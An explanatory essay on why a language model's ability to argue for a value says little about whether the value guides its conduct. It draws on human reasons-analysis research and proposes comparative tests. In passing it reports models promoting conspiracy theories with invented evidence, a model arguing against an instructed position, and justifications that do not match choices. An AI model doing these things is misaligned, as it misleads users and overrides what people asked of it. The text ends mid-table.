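# Why fluent reason-giving is a weak test of value grounding in language models

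## How psychologists test whether a value has reasons behind it

A value is grounded when it and the reasons for it help determine what someone does across different situations. People can profess a value, and even argue well for it, without acting on it. Someone who has valued honesty all their life may also have very little to say about why it matters. Since at least the 1960s, social psychologists have studied how well people can support their firmest beliefs. Researchers now ask a similar question about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because their answers often profess values and give reasons for them.

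A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, each piece a likely continuation of everything before it. Developers train it on a vast amount of human writing, which contains arguments for and against almost every value people have debated.

Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers show the model examples of good replies and reward the outputs that human or automated judges prefer. This stage shapes the model's manner, its refusals and the values stated in its replies.

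A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer. Writing out intermediate steps often improves the answer to a hard problem. The text reads like a record of how the model reached its conclusion, but it may be inaccurate.

Psychologists have tested whether people's values are grounded by asking for reasons, but they scored something other than the reasons themselves. That choice matters for testing language models, because a model can argue well for almost any value on request.

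### Beliefs that nobody has had to defend

In this research, a value is an abstract goal or standard, such as equality, freedom or helpfulness, that a person uses to guide judgement and conduct. *The Use of Social Values* (Frost, 2006) contrasts this abstract standard with an attitude, which is a liking or dislike for a particular thing. Liking chocolate affects how someone behaves around chocolate, but valuing self-discipline also affects how they revise for exams and much else. Researchers usually measure values by asking people to rate them. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, for instance, had people in dozens of countries rate how important 56 ideals were as guiding principles in their lives.

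A truism is a belief that nearly everyone shares and hardly anyone questions, so its holders get little practice defending it. They lack cognitive support, meaning the beliefs and arguments a person already has that back a value. An argument that someone makes up because an experimenter has just asked for one is not cognitive support, though it may become so later.

The idea comes from research on beliefs more ordinary than equality. McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, picked four health beliefs that college students accepted as truisms: that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray for tuberculosis, that penicillin has been a great benefit almost without exception, that people should brush their teeth after every meal, and that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. The 168 students in the main experiment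 thought they were helping to develop a test of analytic thinking. They read passages of about 600 words, underlined the crucial clause in each paragraph, and later rated their agreement with each belief on a 15-point scale.

Some of the passages attacked a truism, a belief that these students had seldom had cause to doubt. A student might read that yearly check-ups would swamp medical facilities and get in the way of specialisation, supported by purportedly factual detail. Students' agreement with a belief averaged 12.44 when they had read nothing for or against it, and 9.94 when they had read only one short essay attacking it.

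McGuire proposed that people protect their beliefs mainly by avoiding counterarguments, and that with a truism they avoid them almost completely. This leaves them very confident but quite unprepared for an attack, like someone who grew up in a germ-free room. The medical comparison suggested a remedy, and the experiment compared two kinds of protective essay, which students read either before or after the attack. A supportive essay gave two arguments for the belief, while a refutational essay mentioned two arguments against it and refuted them.

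The supportive essay on its own raised agreement the most, to 13.48 without an attack, but it did the least for resistance. After an attack, agreement averaged 10.49, which McGuire could not reliably distinguish from the result with no defence at all. Refutation held agreement at about 12.26 when the attack used the same counterarguments, but on its own it gave no protection against new ones. Students who read both kinds of essay kept somewhat more of their belief against new counterarguments, averaging between 11 and 12. Judged only by ratings taken before an attack, the supportive essay would wrongly have seemed the best defence.

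The main result has been replicated. In *Sixty Years Later*, Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) repeated a companion experiment that McGuire had published with Demetrios Papageorgis the same year. Their 679 Dutch students read the attack two to seven days after the protective essay. Agreement fell by 2.22 points among students with no preparation, by 2.40 among those who had read supporting arguments and by 1.40 among those who had read refuted counterarguments. The replication used one old truism, about antibiotics, and a new one about investing in education. For antibiotics alone, reading refuted counterarguments still protected agreement better than reading supporting arguments, but not reliably better than no preparation.

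In that study's pilot with 56 students, none of McGuire's original truisms reached the average of 13 that the replication required of a truism. Their averages ranged from 6.25 to 11.73. McGuire's own Illinois students averaged 12.44, which would also have fallen just short. So a belief is a truism only for a particular population at a particular time, and researchers have to check that it is one before drawing conclusions from how it behaves.

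### What Maio and Olson did

Gregory Maio and James Olson asked whether values, too, are truisms. In an interview on the podcast Opinion Science, Maio described values as "the backstops for arguments" because people cite them to justify a policy and can rarely give a further reason. This may be partly because people learn values as absolutes. Frost, following the social psychologist Milton Rokeach, observes that nobody tells a child to be a little bit honest. Since few people in a given society dispute its values, few need to work out a defence of them.

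Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, ran three experiments using reasons analysis, a procedure in which a person sets out their reasons for a value and the experimenter then measures the value again. The first experiment tested values such as helpfulness and forgiveness, which Schwartz calls self-transcendence values because they put the welfare of others above self-interest. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants listed reasons why these values were important or unimportant to them, and that the analysis compared their ratings from before and after. This review covers 25 experiments, including these three. The largest had 276 participants, and most participants were undergraduates and most were women, so the results may not hold for people in general.

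Analysing reasons changed the ratings. Russo and colleagues describe the change as a rise in importance. In their summary of the experiments, Maio and Olson say only that the ratings changed, which is enough for their argument.

1. If people have cognitive support for a value, then listing their reasons should bring up material that their rating already reflects, and the rating should stay where it was.
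2. If they have little support, they must put reasons together on the spot. The reasons they happen to find may point to a somewhat different rating from the one they gave before, and the rating should move.
3. The ratings moved.
4. So people had little support for the values.

Listing reasons was the treatment and the second rating was the measurement, so the evidence of weak support was a change in the value, not poor arguing. Nobody had to grade the participants' lists, and a participant who wrote an eloquent page and then changed their rating would have counted in favour of the hypothesis.

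If someone's rating of a value stays the same after reflection, the value may be well supported, but the person may also be stubborn or remember the number they gave ten minutes ago. An unchanged rating is therefore weaker evidence that the value has reasons behind it than a changed rating is that it lacks them.

Measuring a change in ratings requires a comparison group, because people's ratings also change without any intervention. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* describes people who judged the same moral dilemmas on three occasions. Those who changed their judgments between the first and second occasions were more likely than others to change them again by the third. Only a small share of the changes came from people who said they had changed their minds through further thought or discussion. If Maio and Olson had asked everyone for reasons and compared the two ratings, such changes could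 have been mistaken for an effect of reflection. Russo and colleagues report that these experiments randomly assigned people to an experimental or a control condition, which solves this problem.

### Does listing reasons distort everything?

A more serious worry is that listing reasons may disturb any evaluation, whether or not the person has support for it. Some reasons for liking a thing are easier to put into words than others. People asked why they love a friend may mention punctuality and a sense of humour, then feel obliged to rate the friendship by how impressive that list looks. If so, the change in ratings in the first experiment was a side effect of the task, and it doesn't show that the original ratings lacked support.

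The worry is awkward for Maio and Olson because they also suppose that people find a small, unrepresentative set of reasons and adjust their views to fit it. The two accounts differ on whether already having reasons for a value would prevent this adjustment, which can be tested.

Experiment 2 gave some participants cognitive support for the values and gave others none. Analysing reasons changed the ratings only among participants who had not received the support. If the task distorted every evaluation, the ratings should have changed in both groups.

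This is a good answer to the crude version of the worry, but not to a subtler one. Supplying arguments may do more than fill a gap in someone's thinking. It gives people a list to copy, which makes the second task easier, and it may hint at the rating the experimenter considers sensible. Either effect could keep a rating steady even if the participant hasn't come to hold the value for those reasons. Arguments read a few minutes earlier are also a rather poor substitute for support that a person has built up over years. Experiment 2 establishes that supplied support is enough to stop ratings from changing. Concluding that people whose ratings do change had no support of their own still requires assuming that nothing else caused the change. That assumption is reasonable for widely shared values that people seldom discuss, but less so for other values.

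Experiment 3 tested how general the effect was. The effect appeared across a range of individual differences, including, according to Russo and colleagues, dogmatism. The experiment also measured how well the value ratings predicted related attitudes, which is one way to test whether people's ratings are truer after reflection. Among high self-monitors, people who adjust how they present themselves a good deal to suit the situation, ratings made after reflection predicted attitudes less well than those made before it. Other participants showed no such drop. These results give little reason to think that reflection uncovered what people had valued all along.

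These values can lack cognitive support without being shallow, because cognitive support is only one kind of backing. Frost reports Maio and Olson's view that values draw their importance from strong feelings and from memories of having acted on them. A person can be ready to make sacrifices for equality without having an argument for it ready.

### When reasons change what people do

People can also still hold a value after reflecting on it and yet fail to act on it. Frost recounts a 1973 experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson in which seminary students on their way to give a short talk came across someone who was ill. Among the students who were on time, 63% stopped to help, compared with 10% of those who were already late. It made no difference whether the talk was about the Good Samaritan.

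Maio, Olson and colleagues (2001), in *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior*, suggested that part of the gap between values and behaviour might arise because people who do not know why a value matters fail to act on it when they have a competing motive. In the first of two experiments, one group listed reasons concerning equality and rated its importance, while a comparison group only rated it. Then, in what looked like an unrelated study, everyone divided points between their own team and another team, with substantial incentives to favour their own. Those who had considered reasons divided the points more equally. The comparison group had also been reminded of equality by rating it, so a reminder alone cannot explain the difference.

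The second experiment did the same for helpfulness. This time the comparison group rated their positive feelings about the value, and again the people who had considered reasons were more helpful afterwards.

In *Applying the Value of Equality Unequally* (2009), Maio, Hahn and colleagues report that participants whose lists of reasons included actual cases, such as affirmative action at work, acted on the value of equality more than participants whose lists did not. Listing reasons had not made the value more important to participants or brought it to mind more easily, so greater importance does not explain how the reasons affected behaviour.

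In the 2009 follow-up experiments, some participants thought about equality through the example of workplace discrimination against women, and others through discrimination against left-handed people. A separate group of students had judged both kinds of discrimination highly unacceptable. The two examples are about equally good arguments for equality, since sex and handedness are both arbitrary grounds for rejecting a job applicant. Yet participants divided points more equally after the typical example, discrimination against women, than after the unusual one. In three of the four experiments, this happened after participants read about the example, without having to produce reasons.

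This makes the 2001 result harder to interpret. If the argument itself had changed behaviour, left-handed applicants should have worked nearly as well as women as an example. Because the effect depends on the example, it looks more like practice in noticing where a value applies. Listing reasons may change behaviour because people think of cases while they do it, and the justifications themselves may contribute little. A test of whether reasons govern behaviour therefore has to identify which part of the reason-giving changed the behaviour.

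The behavioural effect may not hold in every setting either. *The Motivating Effect of Reasons on Pro-Environmental Behavior* (Hofstra, 2024), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Groningen, adapted the helpfulness experiment to environmental values and did not find the effect. Participants either wrote reasons or rated their feelings, then saw a flyer for an invented litter-picking event and could offer anything from no time to two hours, the same options as in the 2001 study. The reasons group offered 33 minutes on average and the feelings group 41. The study is too small to count for much against the effect, because it had only 66 participants, recruited mostly through the researchers' acquaintances, and its estimate is compatible with reasons reducing the help offered by 25 minutes or increasing it by nine. Hofstra also cites later work by other groups that found similar effects for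 honesty and health.

### Arguing people out of equality

McGuire's attacks had worked on people's belief in tooth-brushing. Maio told Opinion Science that he had expected a similar attack on equality to fail, because people are so attached to equality that a two-page essay shouldn't change their minds. He wrote one anyway, drawing on disputes of the time about hiring and quotas. He didn't have the exact figures, but he recalled that readers' views moved by 30 to 50% of the scale.

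Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003), in *The vulnerability of values to attack*, tested whether preparation helps people resist attacks on a value. Before reading an essay against equality, some participants wrote out support for the value and others worked on arguments against it. A control group did no preparation. Both kinds of preparation made the essay less persuasive. Russo and colleagues put the difference in how important people considered equality at 0.57 standard deviations, a moderate effect. A second experiment added a passive version, in which participants read reasons for or against equality. Reading and active work on the counterarguments each increased resistance, and people who had done both resisted best.

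The study is most useful for explaining why preparation helped. Bernard and colleagues found that prepared participants used their preparation to produce more counterarguments to the essay. Participants who produced more counterarguments, in turn, tended to value equality more after the attack.

Supporting arguments gave McGuire's students almost no protection, but in the 2003 experiment people who wrote their own supporting arguments did resist the attack. Perhaps writing makes people notice how little they have to say, and reading a reassuring essay does not. But Fransen and colleagues note that in McGuire's original experiment with Papageorgis, it made no difference whether students wrote or read. People may also have more material for defending equality than for defending tooth-brushing, since most have heard somebody dispute a hiring quota. The experiments do not show why the results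 differ.

Attacks can also damage a value in more than one way. Russo and colleagues describe experiments by Kevin Blankenship and co-workers in which a message against equality made people view it less favourably and feel less confident in that view. When participants instead recalled a time they had doubted the value of freedom, they became less confident but favoured freedom as much as before, so a simple rating of the value would not have shown the change.

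### Four measures, and the trouble with taking them together

This work yields four separate measures. The supply of reasons is how many arguments a person can give for a value, and how good they are. Change on reflection is how much the value shifts after a person analyses those reasons, compared with someone who has not. The effect on behaviour is how much considering reasons changes what a person does, beyond the effect of being reminded of the value. Resistance to attack is how much of the value remains after someone argues against it, preferably with a record of whether the person holding it argued back or just declined to listen.

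We have no reason to expect a person who does well on one of these four tests to do well on the others. In the 2001 experiments, people's behavior changed but the importance they gave the value did not. McGuire's supportive essays increased agreement but did not make it more resistant to attack. Asking people for reasons is the easiest of the four tests to run, and it is the only one that Maio and Olson's inference does not depend on.

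With people, the measures also interfere with each other. Asking participants to list their reasons for a value gives them cognitive support they may not have had before, which can change how they act and help them resist a later attack on the value. Psychologists therefore use separate groups of participants. An experimenter working with a language model can instead ask each question in a fresh conversation.

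## Why producing good reasons says little about a model's values

A language model will give reasons for a value whenever someone asks, and those reasons often compare well with people's. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, a model's moral evaluations scored higher for quality than people's, and the gap was larger for acts that directly harmed someone than for breaches of social convention. Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told UAB Reporter (2026) that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning even to the Ethicist column in the *New York Times*. May doubts that this amounts to moral expertise, because a model can perform well without understanding.

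### What it takes for a value to be grounded

A value is grounded in a model when the value and the reasons for it help determine what the model does across situations. Suppose a dealer uses a model to answer questions about second-hand cars, and honesty is grounded in that model. The model will mention a faulty gearbox even if this loses the sale and nobody has brought up honesty. The reasons for honesty also affect where the value applies. If honesty matters because buyers need accurate information to make their own decisions, the model should correct a buyer who has misread the mileage, even though the model said nothing false. It can still write a story about a lying car dealer, since that misleads nobody.

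This definition concerns what affects a model's conduct, so a model could meet it without feeling anything. A model could also meet it for honesty but not for equality, or when chatting with customers but not when keeping the dealer's accounts. A grounded value need not be a good one, since a model that reliably put the dealer's profits above everything else, for reasons that carried over to new cases, would also meet the definition.

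Someone can know what a value means without holding it. A con artist, for example, has to understand honesty at least as well as an honest dealer does. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which a simple mathematical rule could identify moral concepts in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. This is good evidence that models represent moral concepts, but a model may represent a concept without using it to decide what to do.

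A model can also profess a value without that value being grounded. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* describes tests involving acts that break a taboo but harm nobody. OpenAI's GPT-5 consistently condemned the acts, yet often complied when a user asked directly for help with them. It always refused in a comparison scenario where the user had an openly malicious purpose. This may not be hypocrisy, since a person can find something distasteful and still think it is other people's business. But the condemnations alone would have been a poor predictor of what GPT-5 would help with.

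A model's ability to argue for a value is easy to mistake for grounding, because a good argument looks like the product of a mind that cares about its conclusion. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) describes a related difficulty, the facsimile problem, in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without genuine understanding. May, a co-author, distinguishes moral performance (producing appropriate answers) from moral competence (producing them based on morally relevant considerations).

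### The argument in four steps

The case against using good reasons as a test of grounding runs as follows.

1. A test result is evidence that a value is grounded only if models in which it is grounded are more likely to produce that result than models in which it is not.
2. Training on human writing gives a model good arguments for most values, whether or not those values guide what it does.
3. So both sorts of model will produce good arguments nearly every time someone asks.
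4. So a good argument is very little evidence that the value is grounded.

Step 1 follows from how evidence works in general. If a smoke alarm sounds all day whether or not there is a fire, its noise gives nobody a reason to leave the building, however loud it is and even if there happens to be a fire.

The support for step 2 comes from what training in text prediction rewards. To accurately predict essays defending honesty and essays defending white lies, a model has to learn how people defend each. The training does not check whether the model later behaves honestly.

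Step 3 needs more support, because a model might have an argument available and still not produce it. Developers try to prevent this. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, the company asks Claude to "provide the best case for most viewpoints if asked to do so". This is a sensible request, made in a passage about being fair to people of different politics, but it means that Claude may argue strongly for a position only because a user asked it to.

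Models also sound alike when they discuss morality. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that 13 models, whatever their size or design, overwhelmingly wrote in the language of the highest stages of moral development. Some of them still gave justifications that did not match their choices.

The argument is weakest at the phrase "whether or not" in step 2. A developer could train a model's arguments and conduct together, so that models with better arguments for honesty also tended to be more honest. Good reasons would then be some evidence of honesty. The strength of that evidence would depend on how the developer had trained the model, which a reader can't work out from the reasons alone.

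### How much a good argument should change anyone's mind

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over another. To find it, divide the probability of the result if the first hypothesis is true by its probability if the second is true. Then multiply the odds before the test by this ratio to get the odds after it:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a person has cognitive support for a value. Suppose also that, when asked, 80% of people with support argue well for the value, and 30% of people without it improvise an equally good argument. People with support are then 80/30, or about 2.7, times as likely to argue well, so hearing a good argument should raise an observer's estimate of the chance of support from 50% to about 73% (2.7/3.7).

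Suppose a model would give a good argument for a value 99% of the time if the value were grounded and 97% of the time if it were not. The ratio is about 1.02, so a good argument raises a 50% chance that the value is grounded to about 50.5%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

| | Argues well if the value has support (people) or grounding (models) | Argues well if it does not | Likelihood ratio of a good argument | Chance after a good argument | Chance after a poor argument |
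|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 30% | 2.7 | 73% | 22% |
| Models | 99% | 97% | 1.02 | 50.5% | 25% |

After a model gives a good argument, the chance that it has values stays near 50%. Fluency isn't evidence that a model lacks values, so anyone who already had good reason to be confident that it has them can stay confident.

Nearly every model passes this test, but making it harder would help only if it became harder for ungrounded models in particular, and there is little reason to expect that of essay-writing. If an examiner accepted only outstanding essays, the pass rates might fall to 50% for grounded models and 49% for ungrounded ones, but the ratio between them would still be 1.02.

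A test can be useful without being decisive. Suppose a model passes a test by reporting a mistake that makes its own work look bad, and 80% of models with grounded honesty pass, compared with 40% of other models. Because a grounded model is twice as likely to pass, one pass raises a 50% chance that a model's honesty is grounded to 67%. If the cases are independent, each further pass doubles the odds, so two passes give 80%, three give 89% and five give 97%. If grounded models are only 1.02 times as likely as others to write a good essay, it would take about 34 independent good essays to match a single pass on this test.

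Cases are independent here if, given whether honesty is grounded in a model, passing one makes the model no more likely to pass the next. Real cases seldom meet that condition. For example, two cases involving spreadsheet errors may trigger the same trained habit of flagging such errors, and a model with that habit will pass both even if honesty has no wider influence on it.

Suppose that 90% of the grounded models that passed the first case also pass the second, and that 75% of the ungrounded ones do. The second pass then multiplies the odds of grounding by only 1.2. The two passes together multiply them by 2.4 instead of 4, which raises the chance of grounding to 71% instead of 80%. A second case that just copies the first adds nothing, so a tester learns more from five different situations than from fifty versions of the same one.

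### Which of the human tests still work

Psychologists have measured how many reasons people can give for a value, whether the value changes when they reflect on it, whether their reasons affect their behaviour, and whether the value withstands attack. As argued above, counting reasons is not a good test for models. People learn arguments slowly, by reading, quarrelling and having to justify themselves, so a person who has several ready has probably thought about the value. A model learns arguments for both sides in training, so having them ready is not the same evidence that it holds the value.

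The other three tests still work because each compares what happens under two conditions. To measure change on reflection, a tester can start several hundred new conversations, ask the model in each one to rate the importance of equality, and have it list reasons first in half of them. A difference between the average ratings of the two halves would show that listing reasons had changed the rating.

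Maio and Olson's explanation for such a change would not apply to a model. They inferred that people whose ratings changed had few reasons to draw on, but a model can almost always produce reasons. A change in the model's rating would show that the rating depends on whatever text comes before it, which is a different sign of poor grounding. The tester would learn less from a steady rating, because post-training may have fixed the number.

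The behavioural test needs a task in which acting on the value requires giving something up. For example, a model might divide a budget between the department it works for and another one. Some conversations would open with reasons for equality, and others with a passage of the same length that mentions equality without arguing for it. As in the 2001 experiments, this comparison separates the effect of reasons from the effect of a reminder. A third version could give reasons for equality that clearly have no bearing on budgets. If the model shared the money as equally as it did after the relevant reasons, the content of the reasons would not explain the equal split.

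Testing resistance to attack needs more adjustment for models. Recording whether people produced counterarguments was informative, but a model can produce them as easily as any other text. A tester could instead attack the value with a strong argument in some conversations and a weak one in others, then compare the model's later decisions. If the value responds to reasons, the strong argument should have more effect. A model that gives way to both arguments is merely pliable, and one that gives way to neither may be following a rule that no argument would change.

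Grounded and ungrounded models might score the same on these tests, but an ungrounded model can't pass any of them just by writing well.

### Reasons that make a difference

People can reliably act on a value and still be wrong about why they do. *Beliefs Are Like Possessions* (Abelson, 1986) reports a survey of opinion on capital punishment. Most supporters cited deterrence, meaning that executions discourage murder, yet most also said they would keep their view if someone proved that executions had no such effect. Deterrence would have been a good argument for their view, but by their own account their support did not depend on it.

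An operative reason is one that affected a decision, so changing it would tend to change the decision. These supporters gave deterrence as a reason, but it apparently wasn't an operative one.

People may be bad at predicting what they would think if the facts were different, but polls taken over the following years point the same way. *American Public Opinion on the Death Penalty* (Gross, 1998) reports that belief in deterrence held at about 60% from 1972 to 1990 and had fallen to 45% by 1997. Support for the death penalty stayed between 70% and 76% from 1982 to 1996. The share of supporters who cited deterrence as a basis for their view fell from 35% in 1981 to 13% in 1991, when half cited "a life for a life". These national totals don't track individuals, so some people who stopped believing in deterrence may have stopped supporting the death penalty while other people started.

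Gross describes a 1994 poll that tested the effect of arguments on people's views of the death penalty. Before asking for opinions, the pollsters read half of the respondents an argument from retribution in favour of it. They also read half of the respondents an argument that courts impose it unfairly on minorities and the poor, so some people heard both arguments and some heard neither. Support was 81% among people who heard only the first argument and 79% among those who heard only the second, a difference well within chance. Gross suggests that for most Americans a position on the death penalty is part of their identity, like being a Republican or a Red Sox fan.

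Other considerations do seem to matter to them. *Public Opinion* (Death Penalty Information Center, 2025) describes a December 2003 Harris poll in which 69% of Americans supported capital punishment, although only 41% believed that it deterred crime. Just 37% said they would still support it if they believed that a substantial number of innocent people were convicted of murder. Respondents were again predicting their own views, but their answers suggest that many people's support depended on an assumption about the courts that they might never have thought to list among their reasons.

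The words "tend to" in the definition allow for decisions with more than one sufficient reason. Someone may support the death penalty both as retribution and as a deterrent, with either reason strong enough to sustain that support alone. Undermining one reason would not change this person's view, but undermining both would. An experimenter who removed one reason at a time would wrongly conclude that neither was operative, so some test cases must remove several reasons together or start from a situation where only one applies.

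Checking whether a stated reason affected a decision is easier with a model than with a voter. Suppose a model refuses to help a landlord write a misleading advertisement and says that tenants would lose money. A tester can rewrite the case so that tenants get the true facts before they pay anything, then run it in a new conversation. If the model still refuses, either the tenants' losses didn't affect its decision, or another reason, such as a general rule against false statements, was enough on its own. A third case, in which the landlord's statements are true but will still cost tenants money, would help to tell these apart. The tester can observe what the model does in each changed case instead of relying on the model's prediction of what it would do.

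### Objections

Lawyers argue for whoever hires them, and competitive debaters often defend a side someone else picked. Nobody concludes that they have no values, and arguing on request doesn't show that models have none either. But a lawyer's closing speech is poor evidence of what the lawyer believes. Better evidence includes which clients the lawyer turns away and whether they keep a promise when it becomes difficult. Observers also have good reason to assume that a lawyer has some values, because nearly everybody does, but they have less reason to assume this about a model. Lawyers also have a life outside work, where nobody assigns them a side, whereas most of a model's conversations begin with somebody's instructions.

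A bigger difficulty for the argument is that models don't argue equally well for everything. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) put 300 contested questions to four models and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently across rewordings. The models then debated these questions before a less capable model acting as judge. All four were more persuasive when defending the answer they had originally given. If that result holds up, a model's arguments do reveal something about its views.

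However, the more persuasive arguments were not rated higher in quality. When another model compared arguments that the same debater had written for each side, it rated those against the debater's original answer as clearer and more relevant. Anyone who took the clearest arguments as a sign of conviction would have concluded that the models held the opposite of their actual views.

The advantage in persuasion may also come partly from the judge. In repeated debates on the same question, it chose the same side about 85% of the time, and Carro and colleagues think its prior beliefs played a substantial part. If the debaters tended to share those beliefs, a model defending its own answer was often defending the one the judge already favoured. The experiment also recorded a stable answer to a question as a model's belief. Even a perfect signal of that would show what the model professes, but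 not whether it acts accordingly.

Outright refusals are more informative, because refusing to argue for something is conduct. A tester would want to know what triggers the refusal. A model that won't write a recruiting speech for a violent movement, but will explain to a history class why such speeches worked, may be responding to the likely harm. If it refuses both, it may be reacting to the topic.

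A poor argument would still count against grounding. On the illustrative figures above, it would cut the chance of grounding from 50% to 25%, almost as low as for a person, but only 2% of tests would produce one. Less familiar material may produce more failures. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) found that several models did worse than people at spotting the morally relevant features of new cases. A model can hardly act on a consideration it has missed, so these failures are evidence against grounding in such cases. Success would be weaker evidence for grounding, since an ungrounded model may also be good at spotting what matters.

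All of this assumes that a model has values that could be grounded. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) give some reason to doubt this in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. They tested nine leading models in three simulated jobs. In one, the model detects a chemical leak and must either stop it at once or obey an instruction to wait for legal review. Rewording a situation without changing any morally relevant fact changed how often a model chose a given action by up to 99 percentage points. Doing well at one job did not predict doing well at another. Libert and colleagues suggest that agents built on language models are not yet the kind of thing that can meaningfully be aligned with human values.

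That conclusion is stronger than their results require. If rewording reverses a choice that honesty ought to settle, then honesty is not grounded in that situation. This is discouraging, but it doesn't make the question of grounding meaningless. The wording effect also appeared in dilemmas with two defensible options, where small changes are likely to matter most. A model could waver over whether to stop the leak and still always refuse to falsify a report of the leak's size. But the results do rule out easy generalisation. A tester who finds that honesty holds in one job should claim it only for that job until other jobs and other wordings give the same result.

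## Reasons supplied for opposite positions and for choices never made

To test how readily language models produce reasons, researchers have asked the same model to argue both sides of a question. Others have asked models, and people, to explain choices they never made.

### Arguing for both sides

In *Moral Mimicry*, Simmons (2022) told early language models from OpenAI and Meta which verdict to justify. Each prompt described a situation, gave the model a liberal or conservative identity, and declared the act moral or immoral. The model then had about 50 words to give a reason. Each model received 12,000 prompts, made up of four versions of each of 3,000 situations.

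Simmons scored the replies using moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral views rest on a few basic concerns. According to the theory, American liberals appeal mainly to care and fairness, while conservatives appeal more than liberals do to loyalty, authority and sanctity. Simmons used three dictionaries to count the words associated with each concern. With four models, five concerns and three dictionaries, there were 60 comparisons between "liberal" and "conservative" replies. The difference was in the direction the theory predicts in 49 of them, and the other 11 differences were all smaller than one percentage point. Changing the identity in the prompt changed the kind of reason a model gave for the same verdict on the same act.

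Counting words is crude, since a reply that dismisses authority scores the same as one that defends it. But *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) found the same pattern in newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Conservative personas led the models to stress loyalty, authority and sanctity, while liberal personas led them to stress care and fairness. The personas mostly changed how heavily the models blamed someone, not whether they did.

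Guo, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Moral Stances of Large Language Models on Sexist Content*, asked for arguments that a developer would have more reason to prevent. They used 2,140 social media posts whose sexism was indirect, such as stereotypes and backhanded compliments. Eight models argued that each post was sexist and also that it was not, citing moral values both times. Six people assessed 600 pairs of these arguments. Depending on the model, they rated 71% to 92% of the criticisms and 78% to 94% of the defences at least somewhat helpful for understanding why someone might or might not, respectively, call the post sexist.

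GPT-3.5 tended to attack the posts by appealing to care and equality, and to defend them by appealing to loyalty, authority and getting what one deserves. Models defended even posts they had classified as sexist. Some defences were absurd, such as Llama 2's argument that a post calling women accessories recognised their worth as human beings.

When GPT-4 rated the full set of arguments, it gave the defences lower marks than the criticisms. The models' values alone can't explain this gap, because Guo and colleagues ran the same exercise on posts that were not sexist and found that the case for calling a post sexist was still easier to write.

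The study can't show how common this ability was in 2024, because Guo and colleagues started with 14 models and kept only the eight that wrote relevant, fluent arguments. Claude 2 declined to defend any of the posts. The people who originally labelled the posts had also disagreed about nearly half of them, so some of the defences may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous remarks.

More recent models can argue for both sides well enough to change people's minds. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale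 when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when arguing against. The difference in size between the two effects was well within chance.

The last experiment used the ordinary versions of four leading models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in conspiracy theories by 23 points and lowered it by 17, Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16 and lowered it by 25, and Grok 4 moved it by about 20 points in either direction. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to argue for a conspiracy, it did so in only 21% of conversations and usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14 points.

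Participants' ratings would not have revealed which side a model favoured. In the first two experiments, they rated the arguments for a conspiracy as slightly stronger than the arguments against it. Across all four experiments, counting only conversations in which the model argued as instructed, they rated the model slightly more highly when it argued against the conspiracy. GPT-5.2's refusals set it apart from the other models.

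Facts did limit the models to some extent. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its power to promote conspiracies fell by about two-thirds. In roughly 15% of those conversations it failed to argue for the theory, often because it presented accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Values are harder to check this way. Putting loyalty above fairness isn't a factual error, so a model can argue for either using only true statements.

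Some of models' ability to argue opposite positions is deliberate. Anthropic asks Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints and, Fortune (2025) reports, tests models for what it calls political even-handedness. The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics, according to eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%. To the extent that the test works, a model scores well when its arguments don't reveal which side it favours.

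Anthropic uses language models to grade these replies, and the graders can miss failures. Its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes pairs of replies that GPT-5 rated as even-handed even though one reply sounded helpful and neutral without doing what the user had asked.

Anthropic also does not consider it dishonest for Claude to argue a side it does not hold. The company calls playing devil's advocate a performative assertion, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. Both speaker and listener understand that the speaker is not vouching for the claim.

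### Moral language from the top of the scale

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg proposed that people's moral reasoning develops through six stages. He presented people with a dilemma and scored their justification rather than their verdict. In the best-known case, a man called Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug he can't afford. At the lowest two stages people reason from punishment and self-interest, at the middle two from other people's expectations and the law, and at the highest two from abstract principles.

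In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Aryan Kasat and colleagues gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas, including the Heinz case, the runaway trolley, an overloaded lifeboat and a doctor deciding whether to tell a patient the truth. They posed each dilemma in three ways: as a plain question, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. Another language model then assigned a Kohlberg stage to each of the more than 600 responses.

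| Stage | An example of such a reason in the Heinz case | Model responses | Human adults, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heinz will go to prison if he steals | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | Heinz would be worse off without his wife | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | A good husband would do it | 3% | 15% |
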